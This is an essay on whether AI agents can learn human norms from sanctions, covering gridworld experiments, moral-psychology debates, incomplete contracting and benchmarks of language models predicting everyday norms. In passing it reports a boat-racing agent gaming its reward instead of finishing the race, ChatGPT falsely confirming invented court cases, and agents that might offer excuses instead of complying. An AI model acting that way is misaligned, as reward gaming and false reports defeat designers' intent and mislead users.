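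In *Norm violations and punishments across human societies*, Garfield, Ringen and colleagues (2023) coded ethnographic documents on 131 largely non-industrial societies. They found that reputational punishments were associated with egalitarian societies and with those that did not store food, while material punishments, such as fines, were associated with food storage. The berry game resembles a society with material punishments, whereas the Ju/'hoansi are closer to the societies with reputational ones.

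Neither experiment matches how some societies enforce norms. Garfield and colleagues describe a study of 444 transgressions among the Mentawai, horticulturalists in Indonesia, which found no evidence that third parties punished offenders. Third parties often mediated, but victims and other aggrieved parties were the ones who demanded punishment. An agent that learned about norms only from bystanders' sanctions would have had little to learn from there.

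The berry game's label is unusually good, even compared with those that human officials give offenders. The mark appears at the moment of the offence, never falls on an innocent agent and is visible to everyone except the offender. Human institutions are slower, make mistakes and may not explain their decisions. Garfield and colleagues quote an account of Bambara clergy in West Africa who levied some fines for reasons known only to themselves. The Icelandic example shows that a public label is realistic in some settings, but an agent among the Ju/'hoansi or in most offices would have to manage without one, and the example does not show that it could.

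### An altar that announces the rule

The remaining reply is that people could make sanctions easier for machines to interpret by announcing what is punishable. This is the idea behind the institutions that Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell want AI agents to consult. Trivedi, Chandak and colleagues, including Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, built a gridworld version of it in *Altared Environments* (2024), a short workshop paper.

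The setting is a variant of Allelopathic Harvest. A three-by-three "altar" in the middle of the map shows the approved colour. An agent that steps onto it stores the image in a memory slot, which becomes part of the agent's observations. The agents don't know at first that the image is related to punishment.

Trivedi and colleagues compared three conditions:

- **Free sanctioning:** agents can fire at anyone at no cost, and the target loses ten points.
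- **Hidden rule:** the target still loses ten points, while the agent that fires gains ten if the target is any colour other than red and loses ten if the target is red.
- **Altar:** the payoffs are the same as under the hidden rule, and the altar shows red.

The free-sanctioning agents never settled on a colour. In both other conditions, more than 95 per cent of the berries ended up red. Agents with the altar earned more throughout training than those with the hidden rule, and fewer of them were free-riding or planting other colours in the maps the paper shows. Altar agents also punished offenders more and more often as training went on, while hidden-rule agents largely stopped. Trivedi and colleagues think the altar helped agents connect the content of the norm with the rewards for enforcing it.

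The designers still supplied nearly everything in the table above. They chose the norm, made colours show who had planted what, and rewarded agents for punishing. A correct hit on a free-rider earns ten points, as much as eating five to ten berries. Eating can turn an agent grey until it plants again, which gives the others a steady supply of targets. The rise in correct hits may therefore reflect agents learning to collect these points as much as learning to uphold a social order. The published reward curves exclude what agents gained or lost by punishing, so they do not settle the question.

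It is also unclear whether the agents used the altar at all. It showed red throughout the reported experiments, so it gave agents no information that would help them choose between colours. The rewards always favoured red, so an agent could learn to hit everyone who wasn't red without ever looking at the altar, as hidden-rule agents did. The altar may have sped up learning in some other way, or the two conditions may have differed by chance. Trivedi and colleagues do not report how many times they trained each group, so chance is hard to rule out.

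Changing the altar would be a simple way to test whether agents read it. If agents trained with a red altar entered a world with a green one and began to punish those who planted red, they would have to be reading the altar. Agents that had only seen red altars would probably fail, so the altar's colour would have to vary during training, and the rewards for punishing would have to vary with it. *Altared Environments* leaves institutions whose rules change, or which contradict one another, to future research. It also predicts that agents that have learned to recognise altars will adapt quickly to new environments, but reports no test of this.

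The reply is still a good practical proposal. An agent that can look up a rule doesn't have to infer it from silences and jokes, and an institution can announce a rule before anyone has broken it. But the agent would need to know which institution has authority over a given question, and whether people enforce what it announces. Many norms also have no institution behind them. The Ju/'hoansi could take some particularly difficult disputes to courts, first Tswana and later Namibian, but they handled most violations by talking.

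## Is avoiding punishment the same as normative judgment?

Suppose an agent could do for itself everything the gridworld designers did for it. It could notice a sanction, tell it apart from a warning and trace it to the right act. The agent would then know what its community punishes. But punishment might still matter to it only as a loss of points, and it might obey a norm only when obeying gave it a higher score.

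### When a sanction is only a price

A delivery company might budget for parking fines. The city intends the fine to signal that nobody should block the road, but the company treats it as a fee and pays it whenever the delivery is worth more.

An agent that only maximises points has reason to act like the company. In the berry game, a taboo berry earns four points and a hit from the beam takes away 35. If p is the probability that eating the berry leads to a hit, the agent gains 4 − 35p points on average. Eating it is worthwhile whenever p is below 4/35, or about 11 per cent.

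This assumes that the agent would otherwise eat nothing. A permitted berry is usually nearby, which reduces the gain from eating the taboo one. As an invented example, suppose an agent eats a berry every four steps, so that each step is worth about one point, and the nearest permitted berry is one step further away than the taboo one. Eating the taboo berry then saves one step, or about one point, so it is worthwhile only if p is below 1/35, or about 3 per cent.

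Delaying a punishment also weakens its deterrent effect. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, a guaranteed loss of 35 points counts for less than four points now if it comes more than about 215 steps later. The agents don't calculate this, but training pushes them towards the behaviour they would choose if they did.

One result from the berry study seems to count against this picture. When Köster and colleagues put copies of trained agents alone in a small room with a taboo berry, the copies tended to avoid it, although nobody was there to punish them. They seem to have avoided it out of habit, like a driver who stops at a red light on an empty road.

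But being alone did not protect agents from punishment in the game where they had trained. An offender stays marked until someone hits it, so an agent that ate a taboo berry alone could still expect to be hit when it met the others. An agent that cared only about avoiding punishment would therefore have learned to avoid the berry everywhere. Researchers could separate the two explanations by making the mark fade after a few steps. If agents then learned to eat taboo berries in private, they would be competent but not compliant.

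On Hadfield and Weingast's account, penalties can be enough to keep order, as long as punishment is likely. They would be a weaker safeguard against an AI system that was much better than people at avoiding detection.

### Rules that look alike to the agents

Köster and colleagues say that the important rule and the silly rule are equivalent from the agents' viewpoint. Breaking either one leads to the same punishment, so an agent could obey both perfectly without having learned that one of them protects it.

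The developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel argued in *The Development of Social Knowledge* (1983) that people distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. Moral rules, such as the rule against hitting, concern harm, fairness and rights. Conventional rules, such as the rule against wearing pyjamas to school, keep social life orderly, and another community could easily have different ones. To test whether children draw this distinction, researchers ask them whether an act would be all right if the teacher allowed it, or if another school had no rule against it. Children as young as three or four tend to say that wearing pyjamas would then be fine but hitting would still be wrong.

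Researchers could run a similar test on the berry agents by switching off the punishment and continuing the training. The agents would probably start eating both colours again, since they had learned only that eating either one led to a hit. In Turiel's terms, they would be treating both rules as conventions.

This wouldn't be a fair test, though, because the poison harms only the agent that eats it, which makes the rule against pink berries closer to health advice than a moral rule. A better test would use a berry that poisons the *neighbours* of whoever eats it. Without sanctions, a selfish agent would have no reason to avoid this berry. An agent trained on the group's average reward, like the prosocial agents in Melting Pot, could learn to avoid it from the harm alone, even if nobody objected. Turiel thought children learn about hitting in a similar way, largely by seeing what it does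 to the victim. If he was right, an agent that learns only from sanctions would miss part of what a four-year-old knows.

Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007) challenge Turiel's distinction in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*. They point out that most of the evidence concerns the kinds of harm that happen in a playground, and they asked adults about other kinds. Participants were much more willing to accept a ship's officer whipping a sailor centuries ago, when whipping was a common and legal punishment, than today. They also judged the rough treatment of military trainees partly by whether the authorities permitted it. On Turiel's theory, permission should make this kind of difference only to conventional rules.

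This makes it unreasonable to demand that a machine sort every rule into one of two kinds, since people may not do so either. But it doesn't bring the berry agents any closer to judgment. People may disagree about when permission excuses a harm, but the berry agents' training gives them no information about harm to others to weigh against permission.

The answers about the sailor are also ambiguous. Someone who says the whipping was "OK" in 1700 may mean that it was right, or only that nobody at the time would have blamed the officer.

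### Receiving blame and deserving it

Hadfield and her co-authors take Adam Smith's impartial spectator, who judges whether a person deserves blame, as a model for AI agents. They want an agent to predict how the appropriate institutions, formal or informal, would classify an act and how likely people are to punish it, and to adjust its behaviour to that risk. An agent that did only this would be like the delivery company, but with better forecasts. They separately ask for compliance to supply what such an agent would lack.

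Predicting what an *appropriate* institution would say also gives the agent some independence from the people around it. Suppose drivers honk at a newcomer for slowing down outside a school. She can expect a court to take her side, so the blame is undeserved. The spectator works well here because the other drivers are wrong by their own community's standards.

It is less helpful when the standards themselves are wrong. Smith discusses such a case in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). Almost all the states of ancient Greece allowed parents to abandon unwanted infants to die, and philosophers defended the practice. Smith condemns it and blames long custom for the philosophers' failure to see how terrible it was. An agent that correctly predicted how the institutions of ancient Athens would classify the act would have called it permissible.

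Hadfield and her co-authors specify that the punishment an agent learns to avoid, and takes part in, should be fair, but their measures of competence and compliance do not test whether an agent can tell if punishment is fair.

### Norms without points

Two papers by Joel Leibo and others, most of them at Google DeepMind, explain norms without assuming that people maximise a reward. Köster, who led the berry study, co-wrote both. The later one, *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, criticises models like the berry game and the CNM for depending on payoffs that the modeller has to choose. Small changes in these numbers can change the results dramatically, and modellers usually have little to guide their choice. For example, the threshold of 11 per cent above follows entirely from the choice of four and 35.

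In this theory, people act by completing patterns, much as a language model continues a text. A person in effect asks three questions: What kind of situation is this? What kind of person am I? What does a person like me do in a situation like this?

Suppose Alice is hungry, likes apples, and sees an apple and a banana on the table. The likely continuation is that she eats the apple, or the banana if she remembers that eating apples is forbidden. She hasn't compared any numbers. She also doesn't need a rule against eating the plate, because what she has learned about plates makes that continuation very unlikely.

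The earlier paper, *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, defines sensitivity to sanctions in the same spirit. Roughly, a person is sensitive to a sanction if

P(act, given a memory of the act drawing the sanction) < P(act, given the same memory without the sanction)

The remembered act can be someone else's. If Alice hears that a colleague's joke drew frowns, she may become less likely to tell one like it, even though nobody has ever frowned at her. So a sanction can teach everyone who hears about it what their community disapproves of, even if the offender never finds out about it.

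This is a good reply to the claim that a sanction can only work as a consequence to weigh against the benefit of breaking a norm. It also offers another explanation of the children's answers. According to the 2024 paper, people experience their most thoroughly learned moral norms as unconditional and see other norms as depending on what others expect. A child might then say that hitting is wrong even if the teacher allows it because she has learned that norm so thoroughly, not because she has thought about the victim. The paper leaves open whether some norms, such as those that limit harm, exist everywhere because no society could last without them.

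The theory has more trouble with moral criticism. In the 2024 paper, calling something moral asserts that the community approves of it and also pushes listeners towards doing it. Suppose a woman in a slaveholding town says that slavery is immoral, though nearly all her neighbours approve of it. On this analysis, she has made a false statement about her town. That seems wrong, because she knows what her neighbours think and is saying that they are mistaken.

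A defender of the theory could reply that people belong to several communities at once, and the woman may be speaking as a member of a church that rejects slavery. The paper also notes that demands for reform often grow out of people's sense of who they are. These points explain where her view came from, but not why her church was right and her town was wrong.

The paper does not claim that appropriate behaviour is good. It says that people once considered slavery appropriate, and that norms about doing one's share of thankless work still leave women with more of it than men. It also conjectures that newcomers to a population will adopt its norms if they understand which actions are sanctions and think enough like everyone else. If so, a newcomer to a slaveholding town would learn to approve of slavery the same way it would learn the local table manners.

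### Asking what a norm is for

Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that AI systems need to represent the reasons behind values and norms. A list of preferences records that someone ranks one thing above another, but not why. If a society that accepted slavery comes to reject it, the list shows that the ranking changed but doesn't distinguish this from a change in fashion. A written principle such as "be helpful" is also insufficient. When a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, the principle alone can't settle whether helping means giving the answers, explaining the ideas or refusing.

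The proposed "thick models of value" would record what a value or norm is for and how it relates to others. Such a model needs an account of what makes one norm better than another. A norm might be better because it corrects an error or omission in the norm it replaces, because it reliably leads the group to better outcomes, or because people could justify it to everyone it affects.

Edelman and colleagues give the example of an AI moderator that enforces a rule against slurs and bans members of a minority who use a slur among themselves to reclaim it. A moderator that had learned only which words lead to bans would have no basis for making an exception. If it also checked whether the people affected could accept the rule, it would probably make one, since the rule exists largely to protect them.

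However, they go too far in saying that agents trained with multi-agent reinforcement learning cannot recognise existing norms. The berry agents learned to avoid what their population punished, which is a limited kind of recognition, even though they learned nothing about what the taboo was for.

For learning norms quickly, Edelman and colleagues instead recommend the kind of model that Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan used (Zhi-Xuan is an author of both papers). Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents inferred rules but not the reasons for them, and some came to believe that they must not move while facing east. To reason about what such a rule was for, they would have needed the second part of the proposal, in which an agent works out what rules others would agree to. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical.

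People often can't give reasons either, so it may be unfair to hold machines to a higher standard. Psychologists have found that people firmly condemn some acts but can't explain what is wrong with them, and the 2024 paper takes this as evidence that reasoning plays only a small part in most moral judgment. But an agent that could not take in a challenge to a norm would still lack something people have. Even people who can't explain a norm can usually listen to someone who challenges it, and some change their minds.

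Reasons are also harder to find for silly rules. An agent that dropped every norm whose benefit it couldn't identify would soon offend people. There is no practical reason to wear black to a funeral, but in many places it shows respect to the bereaved, and someone who arrives in bright yellow may hurt them. A good explanation of a norm therefore has to include what following it means to people in that community.

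### Could an optimiser ever follow a norm?

All these proposals assume that some AI system could eventually meet their requirements. Sarma (2026) argues in *Agency and Architectural Limits* that a system that only optimises cannot be responsive to norms, however well people train it. The paper is about language models trained on people's ratings, but the argument would apply at least as well to gridworld agents, which learn everything by maximising points.

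Sarma sets two conditions. First, a system must treat some boundaries as impossible to trade away, rather than weighing a penalty for crossing them against the gains. Second, it must have an alarm that halts whatever it is doing when it is about to cross such a boundary, however much it would gain by continuing.

An optimiser supposedly fails the first condition because it has to convert all its values into a single number, so it will cross any boundary for a large enough gain elsewhere. If accuracy contributes 100 points and user satisfaction contributes ten, the system will give up accuracy once doing so adds 101 points of satisfaction. It supposedly fails the second because it never halts and instead moves to whichever option scores highest.

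The point about exchange rates applies to some agents in these experiments. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents lose one point for breaking a rule they believe in and gain one for an apple, so they would come out ahead by breaking a rule to get two apples.

But an exchange rate between berries and punishment matters only if the agent can earn enough from berries to outweigh the punishment. An agent in the berry game that ate an ordinary berry at every step forever would earn a discounted total of 4/(1 − 0.99) = 400 points. If eating a taboo berry immediately and automatically took away 500 points, no number of later berries could make up for it. The agent would still be maximising its reward, but it would never knowingly eat a taboo berry for the sake of other berries.

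Sarma could answer that such an agent would still weigh the *risk* of breaking a norm against other benefits. In poor light, it might accept a small chance of eating a taboo berry to get a good meal. That is true, but people do the same. Everyone who drives accepts a small risk of killing someone, and we don't conclude that drivers are incapable of following the norm against killing.

An optimiser can also rule some options out before it compares the rest. A chess program searches for the best legal move and never plays an illegal one, even if that would win at once. Sarma regards such constraints as external management of the system, and adds that no finite list of prohibitions can cover every new situation. The second point is important, but it is about the difficulty of writing norms down, which would be just as much of a problem for a system that didn't optimise.

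A similar solution is to rank options first by whether they involve a violation, and to use points only to choose among those that don't. According to Sarma, such rankings still contain a hidden trade-off, which appears when the system decides that it has done enough for its first goal and turns to its second. That may be right when the first goal is something like accuracy, which can always improve a little. But when the first goal is to commit no violations, an option with none meets it completely, so the system can turn to the second goal without sacrificing anything.

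The argument also blurs the difference between how a system was trained and how it works afterwards. Sarma points out that evolution selected our ancestors for reproductive success, but people don't try to maximise the number of their descendants at every moment, and concludes that they can still be governed by norms. The same could be true of a trained network. The berry agents alone in the small room left a harmless taboo berry uneaten, although eating it would have earned them four points. So they were not maximising points in that room, even though their behaviour came from maximising points in training.

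The second condition is hard to reconcile with Sarma's definition of norms as standards that depend on context and apply in situations nobody foresaw. Sarma argues that the alarm can't rely on inference, because a malfunctioning system can't be trusted to work out that it is malfunctioning. The alarm has to act directly, as pain does when someone touches a hot stove. But heat is easy to detect without thinking, while noticing that a joke would hurt a grieving colleague takes knowledge of the colleague, the joke and the occasion. People do sometimes notice such things instantly, but that looks like well-practised pattern recognition, which neural networks can also learn.

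As evidence, Sarma cites a 2023 court case in which lawyers filed a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had invented. When the lawyers asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, it said they were. This serious failure shows that the system had no reliable check on its own claims, but it doesn't show that no optimising system could have one. Sarma also says that outside observation can show that a system lacks the alarm, but never that it has one. Sarma treats a person's giving in to pressure as a lapse in a capacity the person still has, but treats the same behaviour in a machine as a sign that the capacity is missing. The behaviour alone can't justify treating the two cases differently.

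The conclusion is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. Sarma allows that a system with other components alongside its optimiser might be different, and calls this a question for each particular design. The argument is still a useful warning that an agent may comply only because nobody has yet offered it enough to break the rule. In the berry game, raising the value of the taboo berry from four points to 40 would show how much of the agents' compliance depended on the reward being small.

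### When the community is wrong, or divided

"Human-compatible" could mean compatible with whatever an AI's community enforces. The gridworld results support this meaning best, but it is a poor standard where the community is unjust. CNM groups sometimes settled on a colour that left everyone worse off, or no better off, than another colour would have, and human groups have enforced much more harmful norms.

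It also matters whose reactions count as the community's. Enslaved people lived in the slaveholding town too, but could not safely object to their owners in public. An agent that learned from open sanctions would therefore have mistaken the owners' norms for everyone's.

Disagreement about basic values raises a different difficulty. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* rejects the idea that people share a hidden goal that an AI system could discover and pursue for them. People live together despite their disagreements because they have laws, courts, manners and other ways of settling conflicts. The paper therefore imagines many AI systems, each adapted to the community that uses it. A comedy writer's assistant could then follow quite different rules from a kindergarten teacher's about what it may say.

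This works for comedy and kindergartens, but some disagreements are about how a community treats its own members. Hadfield and her co-authors deal with these by placing smaller communities under a wider order. In the United States, for example, a religious group may shun members who dress immodestly but may not abuse children. In a democracy, the wider order should respect everyone's equal worth and let its members change the rules. This standard is reasonable, but it is a moral commitment from democratic theory. An agent could not have derived it from sanctions alone, since sanctions can uphold a caste system just as well.

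Another approach is to look for what people with opposing opinions agree on. Edelman and colleagues describe a method, developed by some of the same researchers, in which a language model interviews people about hard cases. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks ChatGPT for advice. The interviewer asks participants what they would attend to when choosing a reply. People who at first wanted to tell her what the Bible says often came to care about whether she could talk to a mentor with more life experience. Participants then judge whether someone would become wiser by following one of these values rather than another. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win.

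That is an encouraging result about people's willingness to accept a procedure. It doesn't show that the values they chose were right, or that the procedure would work between groups that refuse to recognise each other as equals. The people a norm harms most may also be missing from the interviews.

Agents that just copy the majority could make bad norms harder to change. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* cites an experiment in which a whole group adopted a minority's convention once the minority reached about 25 per cent. Suppose 25 people in a community of 100 have rejected an unjust norm, and 100 AI agents then join and copy the majority. The reformers' share of the population falls to 12.5 per cent. The 25 per cent threshold may not apply here, because the experiment involved human groups and conventions that were probably easier to give up than an unjust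 privilege, but the direction of the effect is a reason for concern.

An agent that overruled its community whenever it disagreed would be dangerous in another way, because it might be wrong. A safer agent would decline to enforce a norm that seemed unjust, explain why, and leave people to change the norm. In the city where drivers honk at cyclists for being on the road, for example, it would not honk at them.

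Even this carries a risk, since norms depend on people's willingness to enforce them. If agents replaced many human drivers and stopped honking at anyone, the rule against pushing in would weaken along with the hostility to cyclists. To keep enforcing one norm and stop enforcing the other, agents would need to know whom each norm protects and whom it harms, and they couldn't learn that from a record of who honked at whom.

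## What does language add?

Language lets a newcomer ask a driver why drivers honk at cyclists. The agents in the berry game and the CNM games can't ask questions, and they can object to what another agent does only by using the beam.

With language, an agent could tell a newcomer which berries are taboo. An agent that fired at another could say what the target had done wrong. A grey agent in Allelopathic Harvest could plead that it had stopped planting because almost nothing was left to replant. Agents could also gossip, so that those who never saw a violation would hear about it, and they could argue that a rule should change. The altar that Trivedi and colleagues built comes closest to a stated rule, but it only showed a colour, and no agent could question it.

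These experiments therefore leave out much of what people do when they teach, apply or dispute a norm. A critic could object that this makes them a poor guide to language models, which work mainly with words.

### One office norm, with and without words

Suppose Nadia joins a software team that doesn't post in its group chat after six in the evening unless customers can't use the product. Nobody has written this rule down. At eight in the evening on her second day, she sends the whole team a long question about holiday dates, with a joke at the end. The only reply comes the next morning, and it is curt.

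If Nadia has to learn from behaviour alone, the silence could be a response to the hour, the length, the joke or the fact that she wrote to everyone, or people could just have been having dinner. She could test these explanations by changing one thing at a time, but some of her tests would break the norm again. She could instead watch the others and notice that nobody posts after six, but nobody posts in green text either, and that isn't a norm. Then a colleague posts at nine because the payment system has failed, and people thank him. Nadia might conclude that there is no rule about the hour, or that it doesn't apply to senior staff.

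A colleague could clear this up in a few seconds by saying, "We keep the chat quiet after six so that whoever is on call notices real emergencies." Nadia would then know which act was the problem, and she could use the reason to judge cases nobody mentioned. She could infer that a trivial post on a Sunday is probably wrong too, and that an email at eight is probably fine.

She can also reply. If she explains that she thought the chat was silent at night, her colleagues may treat the post as a mistake rather than rudeness. At lunch she may hear about a man who used to post at midnight, and learn what people thought of him without having met him. She might also suggest a separate channel for emergencies, which would make the norm unnecessary.

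But words can also mislead her. The staff handbook may say that everyone chooses their own hours when in practice they can't. A manager who writes "no rush" may want an answer tonight, and a colleague who says "we don't do that here" may be stating a personal preference. Nadia still has to compare what people say with what they do and what they object to.

### What language models learn from text

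A language model starts with far more than Nadia's first impressions, because it has already trained on an enormous amount of text, including advice columns, novels and arguments about who was rude.

Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, measured how much of this knowledge is correct for the United States. They combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as crying on a bus or laughing at a job interview. Then 555 Americans each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers asked language models to estimate the average rating for each scenario.

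Estimates from GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since retired, accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in the average ratings. They were off by 0.68 points on average, and all 555 participants were further from the average ratings than that. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each came closer to the average than at least 98 per cent of participants.

The comparison favours the models, since they predicted the average rating while people gave their own opinions. A woman who doesn't mind swearing on a bus would count as inaccurate, even if she knows that most people do mind. Strimling and colleagues reply that such ratings mostly express what people believe the shared standard to be. A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, gives better evidence because 320 people had to estimate the norms too, and it still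 found the models more accurate.

Some of the mistakes are odd. People gave reading in church an average rating of 6.4, perhaps because they thought of hymns and scripture, but GPT-4.5 estimated that average at 2.7. All four models were too harsh on mumbling at the cinema, which is a considerate way to talk there, and too lenient on kissing. The models also tended to err in the same direction (their errors correlated at 0.29 to 0.60), so agents built on different models and used in the same office might fail to correct one another.

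### Norms in 90 societies

People in different countries agree about a great deal. *How we Mapped the Unwritten Rules of Human Behavior Across 90 Societies* reports from a survey that people everywhere care about not harming others, about dignity on formal occasions and about behaviour that makes sense in its setting. A model could therefore do well in most countries without knowing much about any of them.

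*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) used this survey to test whether models can also predict how societies differ. In the survey, 25,422 people rated 150 scenarios on a scale from −2.5 to +2.5. Four models estimated the average rating of each scenario in each society.

| Model | Correlation across scenarios, within a society | Correlation across societies, for the same scenario | Estimated differences between societies, as a share of measured ones | Respondents further from their society's average than the model |
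|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 49% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 43% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 47% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.33 | 47% | 58% |

An invented example shows how the first two columns can differ so much. Suppose people in two countries rate eating in a restaurant at +2 and shouting in a library at −2, but rate singing on a bus at +1 in one country and −1 in the other. A model that answered 0 for singing in both countries would rank the three behaviours correctly in each but miss the only difference between the countries.

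The last column is an average over the 90 societies, and results varied widely between them. GPT-5's ratings were closer to the local average than those of 94 per cent of respondents in one society, but only 5 per cent in another. All four models also tended to rate behaviour as less acceptable than people did.

The models did much better on some behaviours than others. GPT-5's estimates of which societies were stricter correlated with the survey at an average of 0.62 for kissing, but only 0.07 for talking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more explicitly about norms that involve vulgarity. If so, models are least accurate on norms that people seldom spell out in writing. The survey covered only 15 behaviours, so this explanation is tentative.

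In a test with 16 societies, asking models in the local language raised the correlations across societies slightly, by 0.04 to 0.12. But none of the models, asked in either English or Arabic, could reproduce the differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where people had answered the same Arabic questionnaire.

When the researchers named no country, the models' answers closely resembled their answers for the United States. Those answers were not especially close to what Americans had said in the survey. An assistant with no information about its location may therefore apply a somewhat inaccurate version of American norms.

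The models were also poor at judging how norms had changed. An earlier survey, from 2000 to 2003, covered 26 of the same societies and 120 of the scenarios. Someone who guessed that every behaviour had become more acceptable would have been right on 56 per cent of the scenarios. Gemini was right on 65 per cent, and the other three models on 46 to 52 per cent. The two surveys sampled different people, so some of the measured change may not be a change in norms.

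The survey participants were not representative of their countries either. On average, 70 per cent of the participants in each society were students. This probably doesn't explain the weak results, because the students' average ratings were almost the same as those of all participants. All these tests come from one group of researchers, but Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, describes a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* with a similar finding about moral values. The models in that study tended to overestimate the moral concerns of Western countries and underestimate those of others.

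### What an average leaves out

An agent couldn't infer how Nadia's team uses its chat from even a perfect estimate of a country's norms. People in the same country also disagree. In *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026), people agreed less about situations set within one country than about situations involving different countries.

An agent also needs to predict what will happen if it breaks a norm. Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, distinguish knowing that an act is unacceptable from anticipating who will respond to it and how. A model might correctly rate late messages as rude without predicting that Nadia's colleagues will show their annoyance by not replying.

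Applying a norm to the objects in a room is also difficult. If someone setting a table asks a robot for "the cup", the robot should bring a clean one, even if a dirty one is closer. *Where Norms and References Collide* tests whether language models can use unstated norms like this to work out what a person is referring to, and even the strongest models did not do so consistently.

Finally, the text models are trained on mostly concerns norms for people, and people may expect something different from machines. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) used the dictator game, in which one player divides some money with another who has no say. Participants rated how appropriate each possible division was, and gave lower ratings when a language model made the decision on someone's behalf than when a person made it. The difference was larger for stingy divisions.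 A model that had learned human norms perfectly could still be wrong about how people would react to its own behaviour.

### Why no instruction is complete

One response to all these gaps is to give the agent better instructions. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) draws on what economists and lawyers have learned about contracts to argue that no set of instructions could be complete.

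A complete contract would specify what an agent gets for every possible action in every possible situation. In practice nobody can write one, because people can't foresee everything, writing down even what they do foresee takes too much effort, and courts can't verify some of the things that matter. People also sometimes leave a question open on purpose because they expect to know more later. Even a simple agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

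Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a reward function is incomplete for much the same reasons. For example, OpenAI once rewarded an agent for the points it scored in a boat-racing game. The agent learned to go round in circles hitting targets and never finished the race.

People manage with incomplete contracts because norms and laws outside the contract fill the gaps. Suppose a company pays a woman for each box she carries across a room. One day a vase is in her way. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around it because she expects that if she broke it, she would have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. A robot that had learned only to earn a reward for each box would knock the vase over.

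Giving the robot a rule about vases would not be enough. The boxes might contain medical equipment that injured people need at once, in which case nobody would care about a vase. Or the vase might be sacred to those people, who believe that breaking it would make them less likely to recover. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore think that loading a community's norms into a machine is as impossible as writing a complete contract. They want machines that can work out what a community would condemn in the circumstances and count that against an action, even if their designers never mentioned it. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, which can produce too many different outputs for anyone to specify the right reward for each.

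Some engineers still try to write norms down, and their work shows both the value and the limits of doing so. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a care robot with two rules. If the smoke alarm goes off, the robot must call for help within two minutes. If the person it looks after is lying on the floor, it must call within four minutes, unless the person refuses, in which case it may not call during those four minutes. If someone falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm goes off a minute later, the robot must call within three minutes of the fall but may not call until four minutes have passed.

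Software can find this conflict before anyone uses the robot, and the designers can then shorten the ban. That is an advantage over an agent that has to rely on its own interpretation. But the check covers only events that somebody has put into the rules. A human carer would call the fire brigade immediately, because she understands that the person's refusal was about the fall.

According to the 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, norms and laws have gaps and conflicts of their own, which is why communities have courts and other bodies to settle what they mean.

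Part of the 2018 argument now looks too pessimistic, because language models have absorbed a lot of the common sense that the box-carrying robot lacked. A model controlling such a robot would probably expect people to object to a broken vase. The evidence from 90 societies supports the rest of the argument, since models are much less reliable about how particular communities differ. The tests also didn't measure compliance, because the models only had to give a number and gained nothing by ignoring the norm.

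### Does the missing language undermine the gridworld results?

The gridworld results are far too pessimistic as a forecast of how fast machines could learn human norms. Agents that needed hundreds of millions of steps to learn to avoid a berry had read nothing and had nobody to tell them about the berry. A language model can often follow a new rule as soon as someone states it. Wynn and colleagues point out that a stated rule turns the task into following an instruction, which is easier than working out an unstated norm.

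In another way the results are too optimistic, because agents in a gridworld can punish each other with a beam but can't speak. An agent can't claim to support a norm that it ignores, or talk its way out of a punishment. Language allows both. A persuasive agent might learn to produce good excuses instead of changing its behaviour, and its colleagues might stop objecting without having got what they wanted.

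The gridworld experiments by Köster and colleagues and by Vinitsky and colleagues, though, are mostly about how agents that start with no norms come to enforce and obey them. Language makes it easier to agree on a norm, but people still have to uphold it. Nadia's team, for example, could recite its rule about the chat without ever enforcing it.

The missing language is a much more serious problem for anyone using these experiments to predict what a language model will learn from sanctions. A berry agent has no expectations to overcome, but a language model that joined Nadia's team might have read many times that a quick reply is polite. It would have to give more weight to a few silent evenings than to all that text. To find out whether a model can do this, researchers would have to test it on norms that contradict what it has read, as well as on newly invented ones.

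## Can a language model learn norms from sanctions?

Wynn and colleagues tested whether language models could learn rules that they were unlikely to have read about. They placed a newcomer in a small community of agents that discussed exam questions and had a hidden rule about how to write, such as always including a lightning-bolt emoji. Members shared nothing with a newcomer that broke the rule, and they never told it what it had done wrong.

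### One debate

The questions come from MMLU-Pro, a collection of hard multiple-choice questions. The newcomer runs on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model with about four billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The community consists of two agents that run on GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model. Both know the rule and always follow it.

Suppose the rule requires messages to include a lightning bolt. All three agents first write an answer and their reasoning. The newcomer chooses C and leaves out the lightning bolt, so the other two each reply "No response." The newcomer can then only review its own reasoning. If its next message includes a lightning bolt, it receives the other two agents' latest answers and reasoning. It may find that both chose B, see its mistake and switch. After three rounds of discussion, it gives a final answer.

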